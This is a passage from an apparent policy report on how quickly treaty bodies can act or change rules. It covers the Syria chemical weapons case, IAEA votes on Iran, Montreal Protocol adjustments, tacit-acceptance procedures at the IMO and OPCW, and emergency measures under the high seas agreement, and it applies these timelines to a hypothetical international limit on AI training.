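In paragraph 21 of Resolution 2118, the Security Council decided "to impose measures under Chapter VII" if Syria failed to comply, but it named no measures, so any penalty needed a new resolution. Russia and the United States knew from the start that they disagreed on this point. When Kerry told reporters on 14 September that there was a commitment to impose measures, Lavrov interrupted with "Should, should". On 27 September Lavrov told the Security Council that violations would have to be "100 per cent proved". In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical attacks. In April, after sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the attack.

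A special session in 2018 gave OPCW staff the task of identifying attackers, and investigators later found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine at Ltamenah in March 2017. In July 2020 the Executive Council concluded that this use showed Syria had failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons, as HSToday reported, and gave Syria 90 days to put this right. The decision needed 28 votes and received 29, with three against and nine abstentions. The deadline expired in October and the matter passed to the Conference, according to Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020).

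In April 2021 the Conference suspended some of Syria's rights, including its right to vote. The Trench noted that this was the first use of Article XII in the treaty's 24 years. The suspension came four years after the attacks at Ltamenah, and the Assad government never handed over the missing weapons.

### How much depended on consent

If Syria had refused to join the Convention, the Executive Council would have had no authority over it. The Security Council could still have ordered it to disarm, as it had ordered Iraq to in 1991. But Iraq obstructed inspectors for years, even though it had just lost a war. In Syria, inspectors needed the government to show them the sites and get them there through a war zone. An order that Syria rejected would have been just as legally binding, but inspectors would not have reached Damascus four days later, as they did.

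If Syria had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention without a US-Russian deal, 28 members of the Executive Council might still have voted for some timetable for destroying its weapons, and provisional application would have let inspectors start work. But Russia had blocked action against Syria in the Security Council, which had adopted no resolution on the country for 17 months. Without Russia's agreement, the Security Council could not have ordered Syria to comply or authorized shipping the chemicals abroad. The United States might also have started bombing Syria.

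The deal was therefore indispensable, and so was Syria's consent, which it gave under threat of attack. Trapp calls this "coercive compliance" and thinks it changes how a treaty body has to work, because the state has not decided for itself that it is better off disarmed. Syria's later conduct supports his view. It surrendered what it had declared while it was under military threat and Russia was pressing it to cooperate. It did not surrender the rest after the threat faded, although the orders of September 2013 remained in force throughout the following decade.

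Existing law still made the process much faster. The Convention already had definitions, trained inspectors and a clause for states that join late, so Russia and the United States could turn a few typed pages into detailed legal duties in 13 days. If they had needed to set all this up first, they might well have lost the opportunity.

### The weapons left after Assad

The Assad government fell on 8 December 2024. Syria's obligations remained in force, and the 2013 decision and resolution 2118 were still the legal framework for the OPCW's work. Inspectors had lacked a cooperative government during what the Executive Council called "more than 11 years of obstruction". The new government invited them in and gave them access to sites.

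On 8 October 2025 the Executive Council adopted *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025). Some of the chemical weapons remaining in Syria may be too unstable or too exposed to theft to move or store safely. Syria may now decide, after consulting the OPCW's staff, to destroy such weapons where it finds them. Syria and the staff can agree on plans for destruction and verification without waiting for the Council's approval, provided they notify the Council promptly. Syria must still declare the weapons, and the staff must verify their destruction and help preserve evidence of past attacks.

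This was a modest emergency decision. The Executive Council sped up the process by waiving a step that it controlled, and it imposed no new duty that Syria was likely to resist. It again stated that the decision set no precedent. Only the Conference could restore the rights that Syria had lost in 2021, so the Council encouraged it to reconsider the matter if progress continued.

### The nuclear agency's Board of Governors

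The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, has a similar body, the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, so abstentions do not block it. Under Article XII of the agency's 1956 statute, the Board calls on a state that breaks its inspection agreement to remedy the breach, and reports the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not comply within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The agency's full General Conference decides whether to suspend a member's rights.

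On 12 June 2025 the IAEA Board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance because it had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. The resolution would have failed under the two-thirds rule of the chemical weapons Executive Council, because 19 votes is just over half of the Board's 35 members. The finding did not impose a penalty or stop Iran's enrichment, and the Board did not report Iran to the Security Council at that point.

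In urgent cases, Iran's inspection agreement lets the Board "call upon" Iran to take action essential to verify that it is not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and Iran is supposed to act without delay. If Iran refuses, the Board can still only report it and cut off assistance.

The earlier Iranian case shows how long it can take to go from a finding to an order. The IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but did not report it to the Security Council until February 2006. The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium that July and imposed sanctions in December, 15 months after the finding.

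In 2025 events moved much faster than the procedure. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's vote, the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites nine days later, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency on 2 July. UN sanctions returned in September through the snapback mechanism, which did not require a finding by the Board.

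## Adjusting agreed limits, and amendments that need ratification

In 2013 the chemical weapons Executive Council set a timetable for one state. Many treaties instead set a limit for all their members, which may later prove too lax. Tightening it normally requires amending the treaty and waiting for ratifications. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already on its lists through a decision called an adjustment, which binds them without ratification. This is quicker than an amendment but still slow for a crisis. A proposal needs six months' notice before the parties can adopt it, and the adjustments of the 1990s took another eight to ten months to enter into force.

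### The procedure in Article 2(9)

The procedure is in Article 2(9) of the Protocol, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003) reproduces both the original and the later wording. The parties must assess the controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, and must base any adjustment on these assessments. They do not need a new assessment for each adjustment, and in 1997 they adjusted limits three years after the last full scientific assessment.

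The secretariat must send a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties may vote only if they have tried and failed to reach consensus. Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed two-thirds of the votes cast, from parties that together accounted for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals. This let the biggest industrial economies block a proposal together. The parties later replaced the consumption test with a requirement that the two-thirds include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting.

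If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from the developing countries and 21 from the others. Twenty rich countries could therefore defeat a proposal that the other 130 states supported. No state has a formal veto, but the parties have always preferred consensus, which gives a determined minority more power than the voting rule does.

After the meeting, the UN Secretary-General, as depositary (the treaty's official keeper), must notify all parties "forthwith". The adjustment enters into force six months after this notification, "unless otherwise provided in the decisions".

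An adjustment requires six months' notice before the meeting and takes effect six months after it. The parties can shorten the second period, even to a week, by saying so in the decision, but they have no such power over the notice period. If every party agreed to ignore the notice period, probably nobody would complain, but if a state had stayed away, it could argue that the adjustment did not bind it.

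The original Protocol required developed countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. Through adjustments in 1990 and 1992, the parties replaced this with a complete phase-out by 1996, and no parliament had to ratify the change. A state cannot opt out of an adjustment. It can leave the Protocol with a year's notice, but the remaining parties must then stop trading the chemicals with it. Bélanger and Morin found few environmental treaties that let a majority change the rules for everyone like this.

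States probably accepted it because the subject was narrow and they already knew which chemicals it covered. Developing countries also got extra time to comply and, from 1990, a fund that pays the agreed extra costs of doing so.

### The Vienna adjustment of 1995

In December 1995 the parties met in Vienna and slightly lowered the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry was using as temporary substitutes for CFCs. They also agreed that developed countries would end most uses of methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2010. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), the United Nations' notice as depositary, gives these dates.

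| Date | Event | Days after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1995 | Parties adopt the adjustments | 0 |
| 5 February 1996 | Depositary notifies the parties | 60 |
| 5 August 1996 | Most of the adjustments enter into force | 242 |
| 1 January 1997 | The methyl bromide adjustment enters into force | 391 |

A quarter of the 242 days passed before the depositary sent the notice, although it had to do so "forthwith". After the 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, the notice took about four months. It would therefore be better for an emergency decision to take effect on a fixed calendar date than at a set time after the notice. In Vienna the parties did set a date for methyl bromide, but they chose one that made the wait longer.

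The delay did little harm, because the first new cut in methyl bromide was not due until 2001. In 1997, before that cut took effect, the parties brought it forward to 1999 and the phase-out to 2005. The Montreal Protocol's procedure works well for a danger that grows over decades, where industry needs years of warning. A 242-day delay would be a serious problem if a limit had to change within weeks.

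Adjustments to the limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide bound only the states that had ratified the 1992 amendment adding those chemicals to the Protocol, although the notice described the adjustments as entering into force "for all Parties". A state that had not ratified the amendment had no limits on those chemicals to adjust. China ratified it only in 2003, so for more than a decade the parties could tighten the methyl bromide rules without binding China.

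### Whether an extraordinary meeting could adopt one

Nothing in the Protocol prevents an extraordinary meeting from adopting an adjustment. Article 11 lists adjustments among the functions of "the meetings of the Parties", and the rules of procedure define a meeting as any ordinary or extraordinary one. Any party can request an extraordinary meeting. If a third of the parties support the request within six months, the meeting must take place within 90 days of the request gaining that support.

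However, the proposal also needs six months' notice. If a third of the parties backed a request in the first week, the meeting would have to take place about three months later, too early to adopt the adjustment. The proposing state would have to circulate the proposal first and then hold back the last few letters of support for about three months. Attendance could also be a difficulty, because the rules require two-thirds of the parties, now 132 states, to be present for a decision.

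An extraordinary meeting could still save a lot of time. Suppose the annual meeting is in early November, so proposals are due by early May. If scientists discover a problem in June, the next annual meeting that can act on it is 17 months away, but an extraordinary meeting could act in December.

The parties came close to testing this in March 2004. The European Community had proposed extra cuts in methyl bromide for developing countries, of 60 per cent by 2007, 75 per cent by 2009 and 95 per cent by 2012. The annual meeting of November 2003 failed to settle the matter, and the parties called their first extraordinary meeting to finish the work. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Summary of issues on the agenda* (2004) invited them to decide on a revised version of the proposal at that meeting, so the secretariat evidently thought an extraordinary meeting had the power to do so.

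The revised text was only about four months old by then, but the original had gone out before the November meeting, and the secretariat apparently considered that enough notice. This suggests that a government worried about a sudden problem could soften the notice rule by circulating a general proposal every year, and the parties could revise the numbers at the meeting if needed. This would have limits, since a proposal about one chemical would hardly give notice of a cut in another.

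The parties did not adopt the cuts. According to UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004), several developing countries refused to accept new limits while rich countries were asking for large exemptions from their own phase-out, due in 2005. In *Decision Ex.I/1* (UNEP Ozone Secretariat), the parties kept the cuts under review and put off further consideration until later, "preferably by 2006". They also refused to take up three draft decisions on other aspects of methyl bromide, because these were not on the meeting's agenda. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's list, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*, contains only adjustments from ordinary meetings.

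At the same meeting, the parties did grant the exemptions, allowing 11 developed countries to produce or import about 12,150 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, of which the United States got 7,659, based on figures in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004). The Protocol lets the parties permit critical uses by an ordinary decision, which needs neither six months' notice nor a six-month wait (though a US court later held that such decisions were not enforceable law in the United States). An extraordinary meeting could therefore loosen the rules much faster than it could tighten them, which is the opposite of what anyone would want from a treaty for emergencies.

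We can also apply the Montreal rules to the earlier example of 60 states that want to lower a limit on AI training. We assume that one of them circulates a proposal as soon as governments learn of the danger, that an extraordinary meeting takes place as early as the rules allow, and that the depositary takes as long as it did in 1996.

| | Montreal default | Decision takes effect after a week |
|---|---|---|
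| Detect | 15 days | 15 days |
| Notice before the meeting | 183 days | 183 days |
| Decide | 2 days | 2 days |
| Legal delay | 242 days | 7 days |
| Implement at home | 90 days | 90 days |
| Total | 532 days | 297 days |

In that example, an amendment took 730 days and left up to 20 states outside the new limit. An adjustment would bind all 60 states, which may well matter more than the time it saves. But an adjustment would still take two and a half times as long as the 117-day council route, almost entirely because of the notice period.

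### New substances need an amendment

The parties can adjust the controls only on chemicals already on the Protocol's lists. To add a chemical, they must use the amendment procedure. The original text was less clear, because it referred to the amendment procedure but also provided that decisions to list new chemicals would "become effective" after a two-thirds vote. The parties later dropped that sentence.

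At four meetings in the 1990s, the parties adopted both adjustments and an amendment, which allows an unusually fair comparison of the two. The dates below come from the handbook and the depositary's notices, and the ratification figures come from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin.

| Meeting | Adjustments in force after | Amendment in force after | Parties to the amendment in March 2004, out of 186 |
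|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | 8 months | 25 months | 171 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 10 months | 19 months | 159 |
| Montreal, September 1997 | 9 months | 26 months | 113 |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 8 months | 27 months | 66 |

The amendments took two to three times as long as the adjustments, even though they needed few ratifications. The 1997 amendment required only 20, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), a notice that covers both kinds of change. The amendments also left many states out for years, and the one adopted in Beijing bound about a third of the parties more than four years after the meeting.

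The latest amendment, the Kigali Amendment, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that replaced the older chemicals. HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, but they warm the climate strongly. States first proposed controls on them in 2009. In July 2016 an extraordinary meeting attended by 35 environment ministers endorsed solutions to the main disagreements as a basis for further talks, according to UNEP. The parties adopted the amendment at their ordinary meeting in Kigali on 15 October 2016.

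The Kigali Amendment entered into force on 1 January 2019, 26 months after it was adopted (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*, 2024). The delay came from the amendment's text, which ruled out any date before 2019, when the first limits for developed countries were to begin. The amendment again needed 20 ratifications, and it already had them by November 2017. For each state that ratifies later, it enters into force 90 days after that state's ratification.

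By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), but 22 still had not after ten years. Even so, the amendment seems to be working, since world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

The amendment also made future changes easier. Now that HFCs are on the Protocol's lists, the parties can tighten the limits on them by adjustment, which is faster than amendment and binds every state that has ratified. This helps only if the negotiators list the right categories, because a dangerous new product outside all of them would need another amendment and another round of ratification.

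### Two amendments that took eight and eleven years

The Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, set emission limits for developed countries for 2008 to 2012. On 8 December 2012, just over three weeks before that period ended, its parties adopted the Doha Amendment, which set new limits for 2013 to 2020. The amendment needed acceptance by three-quarters of the parties, or 144 of 192. The 144th party accepted it in October 2020, and it entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to cover.

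The high threshold explains much of the delay. Most of the 144 were developing countries, which had little reason to hurry because the amendment set no emission limits for them. The European Union cut its emissions in the meantime under its own laws, but for eight years the new targets were binding under the treaty only on states that had chosen to apply them provisionally.

The other case, on security, is the 1979 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which originally covered mainly material in international transport. After the attacks of September 2001, governments worried about terrorists stealing material from a plant or sabotaging a reactor. On 8 July 2005 the parties adopted an amendment that obliges states to protect nuclear facilities, as well as material in domestic use, storage and transport. The amendment entered into force on 8 May 2016, almost 11 years later.

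Hardly any government opposed the amendment's aim, but it needed ratification by two-thirds of the parties, and the number of parties kept growing. About 75 ratifications would have been enough in 2005, but by 2016 it took 102. Every new member that joined the convention without accepting the amendment made the target harder to reach. Negotiators can avoid this by fixing the number of ratifications in advance, as they did for the Kigali Amendment.

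### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety covers the safety of civilian nuclear power plants. Its parties report on their plants and review one another's reports, but the treaty contains few precise technical standards. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. At their regular meeting the next month, the parties agreed to hold an extraordinary meeting in August 2012 on the accident.

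That meeting took place 17 months after the accident, a reasonable delay because governments needed time to learn what had gone wrong. It had no power to impose new safety rules. The parties revised the guidelines for their reports and set up a working group to consider how to strengthen the Convention, including by amending it.

Switzerland then proposed an amendment that would require states to design and build new plants to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate land for a long time. States would also have to apply these aims to existing plants to find and carry out improvements. The requirement for existing plants was the contentious part because it could have meant expensive work on old reactors.

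Under Article 32 of the Convention, a meeting of the parties can adopt an amendment only by consensus. Without consensus, the parties can send the proposal to a diplomatic conference by a two-thirds vote, as they did in April 2014. The conference can adopt an amendment by a two-thirds vote of all the parties, but three-quarters of the parties must then ratify it, and it binds only those that ratify it.

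The United States, which has more reactors than any other country, opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave members with different obligations. This prediction was reasonable, given what had happened to the nuclear material amendment, but the argument also suited a country with many old reactors. The rules did not require American consent, but an amendment that did not bind the largest operator would have achieved much less.

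On 9 February 2015 the diplomatic conference dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. It sets similar aims for new plants. For existing plants, it calls for regular safety assessments and timely improvements where these are "reasonably practicable or achievable".

Nearly four years after the accident, the parties had a statement of principles. Its advantages over the amendment were that it applied at once and every party at the conference supported it. The parties also agreed to use the principles in their reports, so governments can ask one another about them at each review. But a state could leave an old reactor as it was without breaking the law. The European Union, whose members had already given it the power to make such rules, had put similar aims into a binding directive in July 2014.

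### Applying an amendment before ratification

Provisional application can remove much of the wait for ratification, but only if the parties have agreed to allow it, the government is willing, and its constitution lets it accept the duties before parliament approves them.

Article V of the Kigali Amendment allows any party to declare that it will apply the amendment provisionally until it enters into force for that party. This was of little use before 2019, because the first limits began on the day the amendment entered into force. It is more useful for a developed country that ratifies after the limits have begun.

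Provisional application mattered much more for the Doha Amendment, because its commitment period began 24 days after the parties adopted it. The parties recognised that states could apply the amendment provisionally and asked those that did to notify the depositary. They asked the rest to carry out their commitments in line with their national laws. The arrangement therefore did not help governments that needed parliamentary approval before they could act, and it let unwilling governments wait.

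States that apply a treaty provisionally take on legal obligations. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy, in 1994 but never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal in The Hague found that provisional application had bound Russia to the treaty when it broke up the oil company Yukos, and ordered Russia to pay the company's former majority shareholders about 50 billion dollars.

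The Energy Charter Treaty also had an unusual default, under which signatories applied it provisionally from the day they signed, as far as their own laws allowed, unless they declared that they could not. With a clause like this, a government has to opt out publicly, whereas under the Kigali and Doha amendments it can stay out by doing nothing. That would probably bring in more states in the first weeks of a crisis, but they could leave quickly. Russia ended its provisional application in 2009 by giving 60 days' notice.

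## Technical annexes that change unless states object

Tacit acceptance treats silence as consent, as the Energy Charter Treaty does, but applies this default to changes in a treaty's rules. Treaties mostly reserve it for technical annexes, which contain lists and standards.

Shipping shows why governments wanted this procedure. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, administers SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. Amendments to SOLAS once needed explicit consent from two-thirds of the members, and those adopted from 1966 to 1973 never entered into force, according to the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping, a Danish research centre. When governments rewrote SOLAS in 1974, they let amendments to most of its technical rules take effect unless states object.

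### How silence becomes consent

The procedure is in Article VIII of SOLAS, which i-law's *2004 Amendments to the International Convention for the Safety of Life* reproduces:

1. A government proposes a change, and the IMO circulates it at least six months before the committee considers it.
2. Two-thirds of the parties voting must approve it, with at least a third of all parties present.
3. The IMO sends the adopted text to every party. They have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if the meeting sets one.
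4. Unless too many object, the change counts as accepted at the end of that period.
5. It enters into force six months later.

If more than a third of the parties object, or parties that together have at least half the world's merchant tonnage, the change fails for everyone. If fewer object, it takes effect for every party except the objectors. Other states then need not honour the safety certificates of an objector's ships on the matters the change covers. A government that only needs more time can instead exempt itself for up to a year, and its ships' certificates remain valid.

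Other treaties combine these elements differently. MARPOL, the IMO's treaty on pollution from ships, has a procedure similar to that of SOLAS but slightly faster. The table gives the minimum periods.

| Rules | Who adopts a change | Time to object | What stops it for everyone | Can one state opt out? | Shortest wait after adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOLAS technical chapters | Two-thirds of parties voting | 1 year | Over a third of parties, or half of tonnage | Yes | 18 months |
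| MARPOL Annex VI (air pollution) | Two-thirds of parties voting | 10 months | A third of parties, or half of tonnage | Yes | 16 months |
| Aviation annexes | Two-thirds of a 36-member council | 3 months | A majority of states | Yes, by notifying a difference | 3 months |
| CITES main species lists | Two-thirds of votes for or against | 90 days | Nothing | Yes | 90 days |
| International Health Regulations | Majority of the World Health Assembly | 10 months from notice | Nothing | Yes | 12 months from notice |
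| Chemical weapons schedules | Executive Council recommends, states stay silent | 90 days | One objection sends it to the Conference | No | 180 days from notice, unless members choose otherwise |

The aviation procedure is one of the fastest. Under Article 90 of the 1944 Chicago Convention, the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts standards that take effect after three months, or longer if the council decides, unless a majority of the 193 member states disapprove. Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it notifies the organisation, but under Article 33 other states need not recognise aircraft and crew certificates that fall below the minimum standards. The council adopted tighter security standards on 7 December 2001, 87 days after the September 11 attacks, and they applied from 1 July 2002.

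CITES can also change its species lists between meetings. Under Article XV, the parties have 60 days to comment on a proposal and 30 more to object, and the change takes effect 90 days after that. If one party objects, the parties hold a postal vote, which adds about two months. If fewer than half of them vote, the proposal waits for the next meeting. Whether a change is adopted at a meeting or between meetings, a state can enter a reservation, and the others then treat it as a non-member for trade in that species. Japan, Norway and Iceland, the countries that most wanted to keep trading whale meat, have used reservations to exempt themselves from the ban and continue the trade among themselves.

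The International Health Regulations set out how states report and respond to outbreaks. Article 59 used to give governments 18 months to reject an amendment, which entered into force after 24 months. In May 2022, the members shortened these periods to 10 and 12 months, a change that the United States proposed and that took two years to enter into force.

On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted a much larger set of amendments by consensus. They created a new level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and required each state to designate a national authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. The World Health Organization notified states on 19 September, and the amendments entered into force a year later. The United States had proposed the faster timetable under which they took effect, but it is not bound by them because it rejected them on 18 July 2025, the day before the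 deadline. Article 55 requires four months' notice of a proposed amendment, and critics complained that delegates had settled the final text only on the last day. The organisation responded that it had circulated the original proposals in 2022, much like the ozone secretariat's approach to methyl bromide in 2004.

Whether tacit acceptance is quick enough for a crisis depends on the periods a treaty sets. In the earlier example of 60 states and an AI training limit, the council route took 117 days. With aviation's three months in place of the one-week delay, that route would take 201 days. With MARPOL's six months' notice and 16-month wait, it would take about 777 days, longer than the 730 for an ordinary amendment. MARPOL's timetable would be too slow for an emergency, but the change would bind every state that did not object, and regulators could write their national rules during the wait.

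### The chemical weapons schedules after Salisbury

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents the Soviet Union developed. Britain accused Russia, which denied it. Four months later, Dawn Sturgess died after spraying her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Novichoks were not in the schedules, the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Western governments had known about Novichoks by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that they kept these chemicals out of the negotiations to protect their intelligence sources and avoid publicising a new weapon.

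*Article XV* of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a slow procedure for amending the treaty and a quicker one for technical changes to its annexes, including all changes to the schedules. An amendment fails if any state votes against it. If none does, every state that voted for it must still ratify it. For a technical change, the Director-General has up to 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the Executive Council has up to 90 days from receiving it to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, it is approved. If a state objects, the proposal goes to the Conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote.

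| Date | Step | Days since the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | Canada, the Netherlands and the United States propose listing two Novichok families | 226 |
| 14 January 2019 | Executive Council recommends the change | 316 |
| April 2019 | Russia objects | About 400 |
| 27 November 2019 | Conference adopts the change | 633 |
| 10 December 2019 | Director-General notifies all members | 646 |
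| 7 June 2020 | Change enters into force | 826 |

The Executive Council made its recommendation on the last day allowed, going by the submission date in OPCW's *Recommendation for a Change to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Russia had made a rival proposal in five parts, which the Council declined to recommend. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, members disagreed over whether the chemicals in the fifth part met the treaty's criteria for listing. Russia then objected to the Western proposal. In September, Russia dropped the fifth part of its own proposal, which allowed the Conference to accept both. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) describes the adoption as taking a few seconds, with a single fall of the gavel.

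Without Russia's objection, the listing could have entered into force in October 2019, about eight months earlier. Members could also have saved time by making a proposal sooner, since nobody made one for the first 226 days. Article XV sends a disputed change to the Conference's "next session" without requiring a regular one, so a special session could probably have voted in the spring of 2019. The Conference could also have shortened the 180-day wait. The sponsors got consensus by taking longer, and this was probably worth more to them than a few months, given what the listing did.

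Novichok attacks were illegal even during the delay, because Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, whether or not the chemical is on a list. The listing added oversight, since until June 2020 a state could make small amounts of Novichok for defensive research without declaring the work or receiving inspectors. From 7 June, states had to report transfers between them, and those with undeclared facilities already doing such work had until 2 October to declare them if they meant to continue in 2021, according to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). That deadline was 943 days after the attack.

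A facility that no longer existed when the listing took effect in June 2020 did not have to be declared. Former Soviet scientists say they developed Novichoks at an institute in Shikhany, and Russia announced in April 2018 that it would demolish its chemical weapons centre there. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that Russia would never have to declare the site if it finished the demolition before the listing took effect. The delay may have done harm by giving advance notice to anyone with something to hide.

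In August 2020, two months after the listing, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW (2020) reported that laboratories had found a nerve agent similar to the newly listed ones but not on the list. A list of specific substances will always have gaps like this, which is why the general ban matters. UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, asked whether the change had solved the treaty's compliance problems or only masked them for a time. It could hardly have solved them, because declarations and routine inspections help with states that are willing to report what they have, and a government that secretly uses a nerve agent on its opponents is unlikely to declare it.

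### The shipping session that adjourned for a year

In October 2025 the IMO's environment committee held an extraordinary session to adopt the Net-Zero Framework, which would amend MARPOL's Annex VI. The framework would limit the greenhouse gas emissions of ships' fuel, and ships that exceeded the limits would have to buy credits from other ships or pay into a new fund. In April the committee had approved the draft by 63 votes to 16 with 24 abstentions, according to IMarEST's *Experts' latest responses as IMO’s climate deal sets course*. Adoption needed two-thirds of the votes cast by parties to the annex, and the IMO does not count abstentions as votes cast, so a similar vote in October would have been enough.

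The United States had campaigned against the framework over the summer. At the session, some states proposed requiring explicit rather than tacit acceptance, as MARPOL allows the meeting to do. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), an account by a shipowners' association, explains that the draft's fixed dates assumed a 16-month wait. If governments had to ratify the draft one by one, it might have entered into force after some of those dates, or never.

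The committee did not vote on that proposal either. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and the motion passed on the final day by 57 votes to 49, according to DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025). The motion needed only a simple majority. If all 49 had voted to adopt the framework, 25 votes against would have defeated it. If it had passed, opponents could still have blocked it by gathering objections within ten months from parties with half of world tonnage, and the five largest ship registries together have more than that.

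IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee "back on track" towards consensus* (2026) had announced that the extraordinary session would resume on 4 December 2026 if the committee's regular meeting that week confirmed it. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that the regular meeting instead used that day for further negotiations. The regular meeting ended with a three-page outline and no legal text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that an American official had threatened sanctions on the ships and cargo of states that supported the effort.

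Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found the outline weaker than the framework. The outline leaves the new emission targets undecided and would let companies invest in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. Negotiations on a new text are due in April 2027, and the extraordinary session could resume on 15 October 2027, two years after it began, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. The rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest.

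The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. According to Gao (2026), in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*, he argued that forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to implement later. He has a point, since governments have to enforce the rules on ships themselves. But most parties supported the framework, according to Carbon Brief, and waiting for the rest has so far produced a weaker proposal and a later date. Tacit acceptance removes the wait for ratification, but the parties must first vote to adopt the proposal.

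### Which rules suit this route

The same extraordinary session was due to adopt stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the Northeast Atlantic, and the adjournment delayed these too. The committee dealt with them separately in spring 2026, and they are to apply from 2028, gCaptain reported. The limits used the same treaty and procedure as the framework, but MARPOL already had such limits for other seas, while the framework would have created a new kind of payment. Some governments argued that mandatory contributions fall outside Annex VI, although the IMO's lawyers had advised that the parties could use the annex for this purpose.

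Tacit acceptance therefore works best for lists, numbers and technical standards that give the details of a duty states have already accepted. Experts can check a proposed change against written criteria, as they did with the fifth part of Russia's proposal, and governments can roughly predict how much it will burden them. SOLAS and the Chemical Weapons Convention make much the same distinction by requiring explicit consent for changes to their main articles.

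The 2024 health amendments are a partial exception, because they added new duties. But those duties were fairly light, the members took about two years to agree on them, and the United States still opted out. The organisation's emergency advice under the regulations also remained non-binding.

Changing a number in a treaty can be as contentious as adding a new duty if enough money depends on it. Lowering an AI training limit slightly might be a technical adjustment, but lowering it tenfold could stop the main business of several large companies. Their governments would probably fight that as hard as the oil producers fought the shipping framework, even if the limit were in a technical annex.

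## Emergency measures written into treaties in advance

Changes made by tacit acceptance are normally permanent, which is one reason governments fight over them. Some treaties allow fast action in other ways, either by letting a body take a drastic step that expires after a set time or by letting a step go ahead unless enough members vote to stop it.

### Temporary measures on the high seas

The high seas agreement of 2023 protects marine life beyond national waters, in nearly two-thirds of the world's ocean. It entered into force on 17 January 2026, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *African States Must Help Write the Rules At the First BBNJ COP* (2026). Under Article 24 of the agreement (European Union, 2024), the conference of the parties "shall take decisions" on emergency measures if a natural event or a disaster that people caused has done marine life serious or irreversible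 harm, or probably will. A large oil spill or a marine heatwave could qualify. The measures may aim only to keep the harm from getting worse.

The parties must first consult other bodies with a role in the area, such as fisheries commissions, but the agreement sets no deadline for doing so. The parties can act only if neither those bodies nor the agreement's ordinary procedures can deal with the harm in time.

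Any party can propose a measure, and the agreement's scientific body can recommend one. The parties may adopt it between meetings but must reconsider it at their next meeting. The measure ends after two years at the latest. Article 24 leaves open whether the parties may then adopt the same measure again.

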